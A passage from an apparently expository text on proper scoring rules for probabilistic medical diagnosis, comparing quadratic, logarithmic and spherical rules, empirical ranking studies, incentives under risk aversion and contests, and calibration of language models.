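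Nau didn't regard this as a defect. Even without effectiveness, moving a statement straight towards the believed list raises the expected score under any strictly proper rule. Effectiveness also requires consistency between comparisons such as the three above, which Nau called "difficult to justify behaviorally". His objection is persuasive because the three choices belong to doctors with three different beliefs. Each doctor makes the best choice available, and none has circular preferences.

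Since both rules reward honesty, the choice between them matters mainly when an assessor's honest probabilities are wrong. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2012) compares two forecasts for a yes-or-no question that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. The table gives an example where the true probability is 0.8, and includes the spherical score, which divides p_k by the square root of the concentration.

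| Rule | Expected loss for stating 0.7 | Expected loss for stating 0.9 | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 0.020 | 0.020 | tie |
| Logarithmic | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.7, the less certain |
| Spherical | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.9, the more certain |

Machete proves that this pattern always holds for two outcomes, except when the true probability is one half, in which case all three rules tie. The logarithmic score can rank the less certain forecast first even when that forecast is further from the truth. In the example, a forecast of 0.7 has a better expected logarithmic score than one of 0.89.

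For a rare disease, the less certain forecast is the one that overstates the risk. If the true risk is 0.2, the logarithm ranks a program that gives 0.3 above one that gives 0.1, and the spherical rule does the opposite. Machete therefore recommends choosing between the rules according to which error does more harm. The logarithm suits forecasts of drought in Britain, where understating the risk could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical rule suits forecasts of extreme inflation, where overstating it could start a rush to buy. By that reasoning, a program that screens for a dangerous but treatable disease should be scored with the logarithm. The case for the logarithm is weaker where a false alarm leads to risky surgery.

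## Other proper rules and how often the rankings differ

Infinitely many rules besides the quadratic and logarithmic ones are strictly proper, and a single construction produces them all. It starts from the score an honest assessor expects, E(r, r), written G(r). Under Q, G(r) is the concentration of the list.

With two diagnoses, G can be plotted against x, the believed probability of the first. Under Q, G(x) = x² + (1 − x)², a U-shaped curve that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at x = 1. A stated probability of 0.8 scores 0.92 if the first diagnosis is correct and −0.28 if the second is, so an assessor who believes x expects it to score 0.92x − 0.28(1 − x). This is a straight line that touches the curve at x = 0.8 and lies below it everywhere else. At x = 0.6, the line is at 0.44 and the curve is at 0.52, so an assessor who believes 0.6 but states 0.8 has an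 expected score loss of 0.08.

Any strictly proper rule gives the same kind of picture. Each statement has its own straight line, and the curve touches each line at one point and lies above it everywhere else, because honest statements have the best expected score. The curve is therefore strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards throughout.

The linear rule has the same curve as Q, but its lines cross the curve. At x = 0.6, the line for the statement 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.56, which is higher than the 0.52 for honestly stating 0.6.

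To build a rule, run the argument backwards. Choose any strictly convex G, draw the tangent at the stated list p, and let the score for diagnosis k be the height of that tangent at the point where k is certain. (With more than two diagnoses the tangent is a flat surface instead of a line.) If G_i is the slope of G as p_i increases, the score is

S(p, k) = G(p) + G_k(p) − [p_1 G_1(p) + … + p_n G_n(p)].

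For Q, let C be the concentration, p_1² + … + p_n². The slope of C in p_i is 2p_i, so the term in square brackets is 2C. The score is then C + 2p_k − 2C = 2p_k − C, which is the quadratic score.

McCarthy gave a version of this result for lists of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage gave another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved it rigorously for outcomes of any kind, assuming that scores are finite, except that a score may be minus infinity when the assessor ruled out the true outcome. If G is convex but has straight stretches, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Counting correct first choices is an example, because its G is the largest probability on the list.

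Convexity also means that learning more can't lower an assessor's expected score, as MacKay points out. Suppose a doctor assigns a probability of 0.5 to a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a test will move that to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. Under Q, the doctor's expected score is 0.5 without the test and 0.68 with it.

### The spherical rule and the power family

The spherical score, which Roby used for bets on urns, uses the square root of the concentration as G. Reinhard Selten's power family uses the sum of the probabilities, each raised to a power α above 1.

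| Rule | G(p), the honest assessor's expected score | Score when k is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | p_1² + … + p_n² | 2p_k − (p_1² + … + p_n²) |
| Logarithmic | p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n | ln p_k |
| Spherical | √(p_1² + … + p_n²) | p_k / √(p_1² + … + p_n²) |
| Power α | p_1^α + … + p_n^α | α p_k^(α − 1) − (α − 1)(p_1^α + … + p_n^α) |

The spherical score runs from 0 to 1, and spreading probability evenly over n diagnoses earns 1/√n, or 0.5 for four diagnoses. If we draw the stated and believed probabilities as arrows from the origin, the expected score is the length of the believed arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so only the direction of the stated arrow matters. The expected score is highest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when the two lists of probabilities are identical, because each adds up to 1.

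Under the spherical rule, a statement that gives the correct diagnosis zero probability scores 0, the worst possible score, and any other statement scores more. Part of Du's complaint about Q therefore does not apply to the spherical rule, because only under Q can ruling out the correct diagnosis score better than giving it a probability of 0.18.

In the power family, α = 2 is the quadratic rule. With α = 3, the score is 3p_k² minus twice the sum of the cubes, which is a rescaled version of the cubed penalty that Norton's method repaired. As α approaches 1, the scores become nearly equal, but subtracting 1 and dividing by α − 1 restores the differences between them. The result approaches ln p_k, so the family connects the quadratic rule to the logarithmic one. Only α = 2 meets Selten's neutrality requirement.

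### Where each rule is strict

The curvature of G determines the expected loss from a small misstatement. With two diagnoses, this loss is roughly half the second derivative of G times the square of the misstatement. MacKay gives the second derivatives for all three rules, and the table uses them to compare the expected loss from the same small misstatement at different beliefs, with the loss at 0.5 set to 1 for each rule.

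| Believed probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

MacKay suggests the spherical rule for finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased. The table also explains Machete's finding that, when two statements err by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic rule favours the less certain one and the spherical rule the more certain one. This happens because the logarithmic rule penalises errors more heavily as statements approach certainty, while the spherical rule penalises them less.

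A theorem by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, relates the curvature of G to treatment decisions. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose stated probability of disease is above a threshold q. The penalty is 1 − q for each patient with the disease who goes untreated and q for each healthy patient who gets treated. At a threshold of 0.1, the penalty for a missed case is then nine times the penalty for an unnecessary treatment. Any proper rule for yes-or-no questions that meets mild conditions adds up these penalties over all thresholds, weighted by the curvature of G. Q weights every threshold equally. The logarithm puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it is more relevant for a disease that doctors investigate at a 1% suspicion.

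### Why longer lists allow disagreement

With two diagnoses, the score depends only on p_k and rises with it under any strictly proper rule, so all these rules rank assessors in the same order on a single yes-or-no question. With three or more diagnoses, the quadratic and spherical scores also depend on the concentration, but in different ways.

| Stated probabilities, correct diagnosis first | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
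| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 (assessor A) | 0.68 | -0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 (assessor B) | 0.73 | -0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0, 0 | 0.54 | -0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.52 | -0.92 | 0.76 |

The spherical rule puts B ahead of A, as Q does. In the power family, B comes first for powers above about 1.26 and A for powers below that. In the last two rows, the spherical rule disagrees with both the quadratic and logarithmic rules. It prefers the list that puts 0.4 on the truth and spreads the rest evenly, while they prefer the one that puts 0.52 on the truth.

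Even for yes-or-no questions, the rules can rank assessors differently when scores are averaged over several patients. Suppose one assessor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for nine patients and 0.001 for a tenth, and another gives it 0.65 every time. The first has the better average quadratic score, 0.80 against 0.76, and also the better average spherical score. The second has the better average logarithmic score, -0.43 against -0.74, because the logarithmic rule penalizes the first assessor's 0.001 so heavily.

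Waghmare and Ziegel note that the rules can rank imperfect assessors differently even with unlimited data, and they see no way to avoid this. If the first assessor in the example keeps missing one patient in ten that badly, the rules will still rank the assessors differently, however many patients are added.

### Bickel's simulation

How often this happens depends on the probabilities people state. Bickel first simulated assessors who each answered one question. For each assessor, the computer drew a logarithmic score uniformly at random between the score for equal probabilities on all answers and the score for certainty in the correct one. This fixed the probability on the correct answer, and the computer then drew a quadratic and a spherical score at random from the ranges possible at that probability. Bickel ranked groups of 10, 100 and 200 assessors under each rule, repeated this 500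 times, and averaged the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. The table gives the results for groups of 200.

| Options | Quadratic and logarithmic | Spherical and logarithmic | Spherical and quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.984 |

In groups of ten, the quadratic and logarithmic rankings correlated a little less, at 0.963 for four options and 0.927 for eight.

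These correlations average over all assessors, so some individual ranks can still change considerably. With 200 assessors and four options, a tenth of them would have dropped by at least 6.9% of the ranking's length, or about 14 places, if Bickel had used Q instead of the logarithm. Another tenth would have climbed by at least 6.7%. With eight options, the figures were 11.1% and 10.8%.

The simulation's design biases the results in both directions. No simulated assessor gave the correct answer a probability below 1/n, so the simulation leaves out the worst answers, where the possible quadratic scores for a given p_k are furthest apart. This makes the rules look more alike than they may be in practice. The simulation also scattered quadratic scores over the whole possible range, whereas real examinees tend to spread their leftover probability fairly evenly, which puts their scores near the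 top of that range. This exaggerates the disagreement. Finally, the simulated group ranged from people who knew nothing to people who were certain. Rank correlations are high in any group that mixed, so they are little guide to how the rules would rank two programs of nearly equal skill.

### The Stanford examinations

Bickel also used real answers from five years of midterm examinations, taken by 1,030 students in Stanford University's introductory graduate course in decision analysis. Each examination had 15 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Students gave a probability to every option, and the course scored their answers with the logarithmic rule. Bickel rescored them under the other two rules.

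| Rules compared | Rank correlation, single questions | Rank correlation, exam totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic and logarithmic | 0.906 to 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Spherical and logarithmic | 0.974 to 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Spherical and quadratic | 0.948 to 1.000 | 0.997 |

Adding up scores over 15 questions removes most of the disagreement between the rankings, but a student near a grade boundary would still notice the rest. If the correlation of 0.991 is Spearman's coefficient, the usual one for ranks, a student's rank typically shifts by about 4% of the places, or eight places in a class of the average size, 206.

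Rankings on single questions were less stable. Averaged over the questions, a tenth of the students would have lost about 5% or more in rank under Q, and on one question a tenth would have lost at least 21%. Students could also have overtaken classmates who knew more. On one question, a student could have put 0.14 less probability on the correct answer than a classmate and still received the same or a higher quadratic score. Under the spherical rule, the largest such difference was 0.21. Bickel found a question on which such cases would have involved 28% of the class under Q, and imagined nearly a third of the students complaining to the instructor.

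Bickel concludes that the logarithmic rule is better wherever rank matters, as in academic tests. That seems fair for a single question with one right answer, but the evidence from exam totals is weaker. It shows that the rankings differ, but measures the differences only from the logarithmic order, so it can't show which order was closer to the students' real knowledge. The students also knew they would be marked by the logarithmic rule, which gave them a strong reason to avoid very small probabilities. A class marked by Q might have written more zeros, and the two rules would then have disagreed more.

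### Share prices and weather

The Swedish researcher Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein ran two earlier experiments, with assessors who had much less information to work with. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) describe the first in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*. For each of 12 shares, 72 people assigned probabilities to five ranges of price change, from a fall of more than 3% to a rise of more than 3%. They did this every two weeks for 20 weeks and received quadratic scores as feedback. Only three had a better average score than they would have earned by spreading their probabilities evenly, and the bankers did worst of the five groups.

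The rules agreed less here than at Stanford. Bickel reports that the correlation between quadratic and logarithmic rankings ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 over the ten sessions and was 0.864 for the averaged scores. The spherical and quadratic rankings correlated at 0.949 or more in every session, but at only 0.855 for the averaged scores. That is possible but odd, and may be an error in the original figures.

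The poor forecasts probably explain some of the disagreement. Assessors who are confident in the wrong range assign little probability to the right one, and the three rules differ most when that probability is low. Yates and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they asked 31 finance students about 31 companies, with six ranges per share. Converted to Q, the median score was -0.15 for undergraduates and -0.20 for graduate students, compared with 0.17 for spreading probability evenly across the six ranges.

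In Staël von Holstein's second experiment, 30 people forecast the weather over three to eight categories. He concluded that the rules gave essentially the same rankings. Bickel recalculated the correlations from the published data and got 0.876 for quadratic and logarithmic, 0.830 for spherical and logarithmic, and 0.982 for spherical and quadratic. Two of these are slightly higher than the figures Staël von Holstein published, so the recalculation, if anything, supports his conclusion.

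Individual ranks differed between the rules. Among 30 forecasters, one ranked 11 places higher under Q than under the logarithm, and 15 places higher under the spherical rule. Another ranked nine places lower under both than under the logarithm. Bickel is right that "essentially the same" describes this poorly, at least for anyone who has to choose or reward individuals.

Other comparisons found less disagreement. Robert Winkler reported similar rankings under all three rules for forecasts of American football games, averaged over several tasks. Machete describes a 2011 study of British inflation forecasts in which the quadratic, logarithmic and ranked probability scores gave similar results for the Bank of England's policy committee and a panel of outside forecasters. Machete also criticizes Bickel for documenting the differences without seeing why they arise, and quotes Savage's view that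 the only justification for choosing one rule over another is how real people fall short of the ideal.

### When the choice changes a verdict

*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, a 2025 paper, calls the literature on choosing between rules "very sparse" and observes that most people use one of a few familiar rules. The Stanford totals suggest that using a familiar rule does little harm for a broad ranking based on many questions with few options.

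On a single case with four or more candidate diagnoses, however, changing the scoring rule can easily reverse the ranking of two doctors, even if both gave the correct diagnosis a reasonable probability. Longer lists make a reversal more likely because the remaining probability can be divided in more ways and assessors usually assign less probability to the correct diagnosis. Studies with long lists and few cases, such as the rheumatology study, should report scores under a second rule as well.

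In small samples, one extreme probability can decide the result. The assessor described earlier gave the truth 0.95 for nine patients and 0.001 for the tenth. If that miss was a rare accident and the assessor gives the truth 0.95 for every later patient, their logarithmic average overtakes the cautious assessor's once there are 19 patients. The rules would therefore disagree in a study of ten patients but agree in one of 19. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that the choice of rule needs most care in small samples. It gives a constructed example in which changing one parameter of a scoring rule for numerical forecasts reverses the order of two models.

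For yes-or-no diagnoses, Schervish's theorem can show whether the choice of proper rule affects which of two programs ranks higher. The test compares the programs' total penalties for missed cases and unnecessary treatments at each threshold. If one program has the lower total at every threshold, it also has the better average score under every proper rule the theorem covers. If the totals cross, some proper rules will rank one program higher and some the other, and the hospital has to decide which thresholds its doctors actually use.

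## When honest reporting stops being the best policy

The proof that honesty maximises the expected quadratic score assumes that the assessor cares only about the expected score. Someone who dreads a bad score, or who mainly wants to beat a colleague, may do better by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

Suppose a hospital pays a doctor $1,000 for each point of Q on a yes-or-no question, and charges the doctor at the same rate when Q is negative. The doctor believes that the patient has appendicitis with probability 0.8. Reporting 0.8 earns $920 if the patient has it and costs $280 if not, for an average gain of $680. Reporting 0.7 earns $820 if the patient has it and $20 if not, for an average of $660. Many people would give up $20 on average to avoid any chance of having to pay.

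### Risk aversion

Economists describe such a preference with a utility function, u, which converts each score into the value the assessor places on it. For a risk-averse assessor the curve flattens as scores rise, so an extra point is worth more after a bad result than after a good one. Bickel derives the best statement for this assessor under the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules. If u′ is the slope of u, it is

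p_i = r_i u′(S(p, i)) / [r_1 u′(S(p, 1)) + … + r_n u′(S(p, n))].

To find the best statement, the assessor multiplies each believed probability by the value of an extra point if that diagnosis proves correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Extra points are worth most when the score is bad, as it is when an unlikely diagnosis proves correct, so the best statement shifts probability from likely diagnoses to unlikely ones. If u is a straight line, an extra point is always worth the same, and the best statement is the honest one.

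The stated probabilities appear on both sides of the equation, so finding them usually takes a computer. Bickel's numerical results use exponential utility, u(s) = −exp(−s/R), where R is the assessor's risk tolerance. R is roughly the largest X for which the assessor would accept an even chance of winning X or losing half of X. Under Q, the concentration is the same whichever diagnosis proves correct, so it cancels, and each p_i is proportional to r_i exp(−2p_i/R). If R is one point of Q, an assessor who believes 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 does best to state about 0.46, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.15. If R is ten points, the best stated probability for appendicitis is 0.58, close to the assessor's belief of 0.6.

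A much-cited calculation looks more alarming. In 1971 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler considered an assessor with two diagnoses, a belief of 0.9 and a utility curve shaped like part of a parabola. The best statement under Q was lower than the belief by 0.2593, or about 0.64. But the stakes matter a great deal here. For exponential utility to produce the same distortion, the gap between the best and worst quadratic scores would have to be worth nearly six times the assessor's risk tolerance. Few doctors will ever face that over one patient. (People who enjoy risk err the other way and move their statements towards 0 or 1.)

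Bickel also found that the logarithmic rule distorts statements least over a wide range of beliefs, which is surprising because its scores have no lower limit. Bickel compared the rules on a scale where an even spread scores 0 and certainty in the truth scores 1. The first three rows of the table apply Bickel's condition on that scale, and the last row uses the original formulas.

| Scale | Belief | Risk tolerance, R | Best statement, quadratic | Best statement, logarithmic | Best statement, spherical |
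| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bickel's | 0.8 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Bickel's | 0.8 | 10 | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| Bickel's | 0.99 | 10 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Original formulas | 0.8 | 1 | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.702 |

Under exponential utility, the distortion depends on the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong. On Bickel's scale with two diagnoses, this gap is smaller under the logarithm than under Q for stated probabilities up to about 0.90. Above that, the logarithm's gap is larger and grows without limit, so the order reverses in the third row.

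The last row reverses it too, for a different reason. An assessor who moves from an even spread to certainty in the truth gains 0.29 points under the original spherical formula, 0.5 under Q and 0.69 under the logarithm, and so has least at stake under the spherical rule. Bickel's scale removes that difference and seems the fairer basis for comparison. Bickel also tried matching the rules at certainty and at one other statement, chosen to favour the other rules, and the logarithm still distorted least. The finding therefore holds under some changes of scale, but it doesn't follow from the formulas alone.

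The choice of rule matters less than the size of the payments. Bickel calculates that, to keep every distortion below 0.03 under the logarithmic rule, someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 should receive at most $1,400 per point with two diagnoses and $750 with four. At either limit, putting all the probability on the correct diagnosis pays about $1,000 more than spreading it evenly. In a 1973 experiment that Bickel cites, Jensen and Peterson paid people under all three rules and found that the rule made little difference, but that steeper payments lowered the probability people put on the most likely answer.

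### Paying with chances of a prize

A grader who knew the assessor's utility function could adjust the payments to cancel its effect. Because nobody knows this function, Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying with chances of a fixed prize instead of money. Someone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it, however cautious they are about money. In the quadratic version for a yes-or-no question, the chance of winning is (1 + Q)/2, or 1 minus the binary Brier score.

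Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people then report honestly. Because nobody can see a belief, they asked for a probability the participants already had. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that the computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. They then stated a probability for red, with $8 as the prize. Danz and colleagues counted any answer other than the number on the screen as false.

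All the students read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. What else they learned about the payments differed between groups of about 60.

| Further information on payments | False reports | False reports when the chance of red wasn't 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chances of winning for every possible statement | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
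| A short verbal description of the method | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

So students who could see exactly how an honest report affected their chance of winning were about twice as likely to report falsely. Only 15% of them gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those with no further information. When the chance of red wasn't 0.5, just over half of the fully informed group's false reports were shifted towards 0.5. A fifth group started without the figures but saw their own chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

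The payments may explain why. A student who saw a 0.8 probability of red and stated it would win with a chance of 96% if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Stating 0.7 changed these chances to 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The mistake also lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents with an $8 prize. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. The calculator, which was meant to help with the arithmetic, reduced false reports but did not eliminate them.

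Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports. The binarised rule should make it irrelevant, and the students' choices between gambles didn't predict who gave false reports. Danz and colleagues ran a similar online test of the ordinary quadratic rule, with 60 people in each group. When the chance of red wasn't 0.5, 39.2% of reports were false with full information and 25.6% without it. Again, false reports weren't significantly linked to attitudes to risk. Economists had long blamed risk aversion for cautious answers under the quadratic rule, but these results make it likely that at least some of that caution comes from how the payments look.

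In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa re-analysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their work supports the original calculations but adds no new participants.

Copying a number from a screen is also very different from diagnosing a patient. In a harder task in the same experiment, the students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to update their probabilities. The effect of full information was in the same direction but smaller, with 33% of answers more than 15 percentage points from the correct one, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups.

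Even a modest bias in reported probabilities can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues had 142 students add up numbers and then state their probability of finishing in each place in a group of four. When students did not see the payment figures, men gave themselves a probability of coming first that was 15 percentage points higher than that of women who had performed equally well. The gap was only 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when students saw the figures.

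A hospital that pays or grades doctors this way would probably do best to tell them that honesty earns the highest expected score, explain briefly how the score works, and leave out the table of payoffs. Anyone who wanted the formula could still ask for it. The hospital may not need to pay at all. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*), payment methods of this kind did not always produce better data than simply asking.

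### Prizes for the best score

Contests create a stronger reason to misreport, in the opposite direction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for a single prize, awarded for the better score. In medical terms, one doctor believes that a patient has appendicitis with probability 0.8, while a rival believes and reports 0.9. If the first doctor honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the patient doesn't have appendicitis, which they believe has a probability of 0.2. Reporting 0.95 instead raises their chance of winning to 0.8 by their own estimate, because they then beat the rival whenever the patient has appendicitis.

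The exaggeration lowers the first doctor's expected quadratic score from 0.68 to 0.635 but quadruples the chance of winning the prize. Switching to the logarithmic or spherical rule wouldn't help, since every strictly proper rule ranks two statements about a yes-or-no question in the same order.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, considering rivals who report honestly and rivals who also compete. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, described doing something similar. He built one model of the games and another of what the other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top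 five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner from the statements and outcomes alone can always make honesty strictly the best policy. An assessor can state infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many possible winners for each set of outcomes, so some false statements must do exactly as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With m entrants and scores between 0 and 1, one suitable formula gives each entrant a chance of

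(1 + own score − average score of the others)/m.

These chances are never negative and add up to 1. An entrant can't influence the others' scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which honest reporting maximizes. If each score is 1 minus the binary Brier score, the first doctor's expected chance of winning is 0.505 when stating 0.8 and 0.494 when stating 0.95.

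The drawback is that on a single case the winner is chosen almost at random. For many unrelated cases, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per case and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of cases grows, the probability that the most accurate entrant wins approaches 1. That could suit a contest over thousands of scans. A hospital comparing two doctors on 50 patients would do better to publish both average scores and award no prize.

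### Getting an assessor to look harder

An honest assessor may still put in little effort. A doctor can report a sincere 0.7 after glancing at the notes, or a sincere 0.9 after spending an hour with the patient. Every strictly proper rule rewards the extra hour, but some reward it more than others.

Eric Neyman and co-authors proposed an incentivization index to compare them. They imagine an expert who must state the probability x that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who can flip it today at a cost of c per flip. After m flips, the expert's estimate has a variance of x(1 − x)/m. Misstatements cost about half the curvature of G times their square, where G is the honest assessor's expected score, so the expected loss is about

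G″(x) x(1 − x)/(2m).

One more flip reduces this by about G″(x) x(1 − x)/(2m²). The expert stops when that saving equals c, which gives

m = √[G″(x) x(1 − x)/(2c)].

Under Q, G″ is the same everywhere, so the expert flips the coin most often when it is nearly fair. If the coin lands heads 1% of the time, the expert flips it only a fifth as often as a fair one. Under the logarithmic rule, G″ is proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)], which cancels the factor x(1 − x), so the expert flips equally often whatever the bias. This gives a hospital a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule if it wants doctors to investigate unlikely but dangerous diseases.

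Substituting m back into the variance gives a typical error proportional to [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4). The index is the average of this quantity over all x from 0 to 1, and lower is better. As with risk aversion, the comparison needs a common scale, on which always stating 0.5 earns 0 and an expert who knows the coin's bias earns 1 on average when every bias is equally likely.

| Rule | Incentivization index |
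| --- | --- |
| Best possible rule | 0.253 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 |
| Quadratic | 0.279 |
| Spherical | 0.296 |

Q ranks between its two main rivals on error size. An expert paid by Q makes errors about 7% larger than one paid by the logarithm. Error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment, so closing that gap would take payments about a third higher. The calculation assumes coin flips that cost little, a yes-or-no question and an expert with no motive besides the payment. Most doctors have better reasons than a score to examine a patient properly, so the ranking matters more for paid forecasters and hired annotators.

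### Language models and the stated rule

A language model has no money at stake, but telling it how its answers will be graded may still change them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated the probability of the condition five times for each of 200 patient descriptions per task. The researchers added a grading rule to some prompts, either squared error or absolute error, along with a request for the model's best estimate.

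The table shows how much the stated probability typically changed, averaged over the four tasks. The first column of figures shows how much answers varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

| Model | Spread on repeating the prompt | Change after naming squared error | Change after naming absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
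| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

For the first three rows, naming the rule changed the answers about as much as asking again. Llama's answers moved much further, but by the same amount for both rules. Since absolute error rewards claims of certainty and squared error rewards honesty, Llama seems to have reacted to the extra wording and not to the incentive. The figures give only the size of the changes, so we can't tell from them whether naming squared error made any model more accurate. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning moved the answers by 0.187 on average, compared with about 0.12 for either rule.

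Honesty is also harder to define for a program than for a doctor. Yamin and colleagues separately asked each model whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability contained everything the model had inferred about the patient, knowing the patient's true condition shouldn't help predict that decision. One statistical test found that, for every model on every task, the decision was still linked to the true condition after accounting for the stated probability. A second test found that knowing the true condition improved the prediction by between 0% and 23%. So in some cases the decisions used information that the stated probabilities left out.

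Training gives a developer more control than a prompt, because it adjusts the model towards whatever earns a reward. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues added a penalty during training, equal to the binary Brier score of the model's stated confidence in its answer. They reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

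The algebra shows why accuracy needn't suffer. If an answer has a probability t of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

t − t(1 − q)² − (1 − t)q².

This is highest at q = t, where it equals t². Since t² rises with t, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

The size of the penalty matters, however. If the developer used Brier's original score, which is twice as large, the best expected reward for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would be −0.12 (from 2t² − t). The model would do better to name an impossible disease with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn a reward of 0. A logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive when the model's best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A developer who wants probabilities for a whole list of diagnoses can avoid the problem by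 using Q alone as the reward, because the model then has no separate answer to choose.

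## What an average score shows about an assessor

One patient's score is weak evidence about an assessor, because it depends so much on which diagnosis turned out to be correct. Suppose the true probabilities for the patient with abdominal pain are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An assessor who states those probabilities scores 0.78 if the patient has appendicitis. One who exaggerates them to 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.945, and will score higher on about six such patients in ten. The accurate assessor scores higher on the other four by a wider margin, and averages 0.055 more per patient in the long run.

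That lead becomes clear only over many patients. The accurate assessor's scores have a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so an average over 25 patients has a typical error of 0.09, which is larger than the 0.055 lead. Even an average over thousands of patients combines how common the diagnoses are, how well the assessor tells patients apart, and how closely the stated probabilities match what happens.

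### Splitting the average into three parts

To separate these, put all the patients for whom the assessor stated the same list into one group. In group g, let p_gi be the probability stated for diagnosis i and f_gi the share of patients who turned out to have it. The algebra that proved the rule strictly proper works within each group, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs. The group's average score is therefore

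(f_g1² + … + f_gn²) − [(p_g1 − f_g1)² + … + (p_gn − f_gn)²].

The square bracket is the squared distance between what the assessor stated and what happened. Its average over all patients is the calibration error.

The other bracket splits again. Let f_i be the base rate of diagnosis i among all the patients scored. The group frequencies average out to the base rates, so the average of f_gi² equals f_i² plus the average of (f_gi − f_i)². Adding up over the diagnoses gives

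average Q = sum of squared base rates + resolution − calibration error,

where resolution is the average, over all patients, of

(f_g1 − f_1)² + … + (f_gn − f_n)².

The sum of squared base rates is the average score someone would get by stating the base rates for every patient. Resolution is the part of the average score that reflects discrimination. It is large when patients who are given different probabilities tend to have different diseases, and zero when every patient is given the same list of probabilities.

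In this example, an assessor uses two different lists for 100 patients.

| Patients | Stated: appendicitis, gallbladder, kidney stone | Observed frequencies | Average Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 50 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Other 50 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.36 |
| All 100 | | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.37 |

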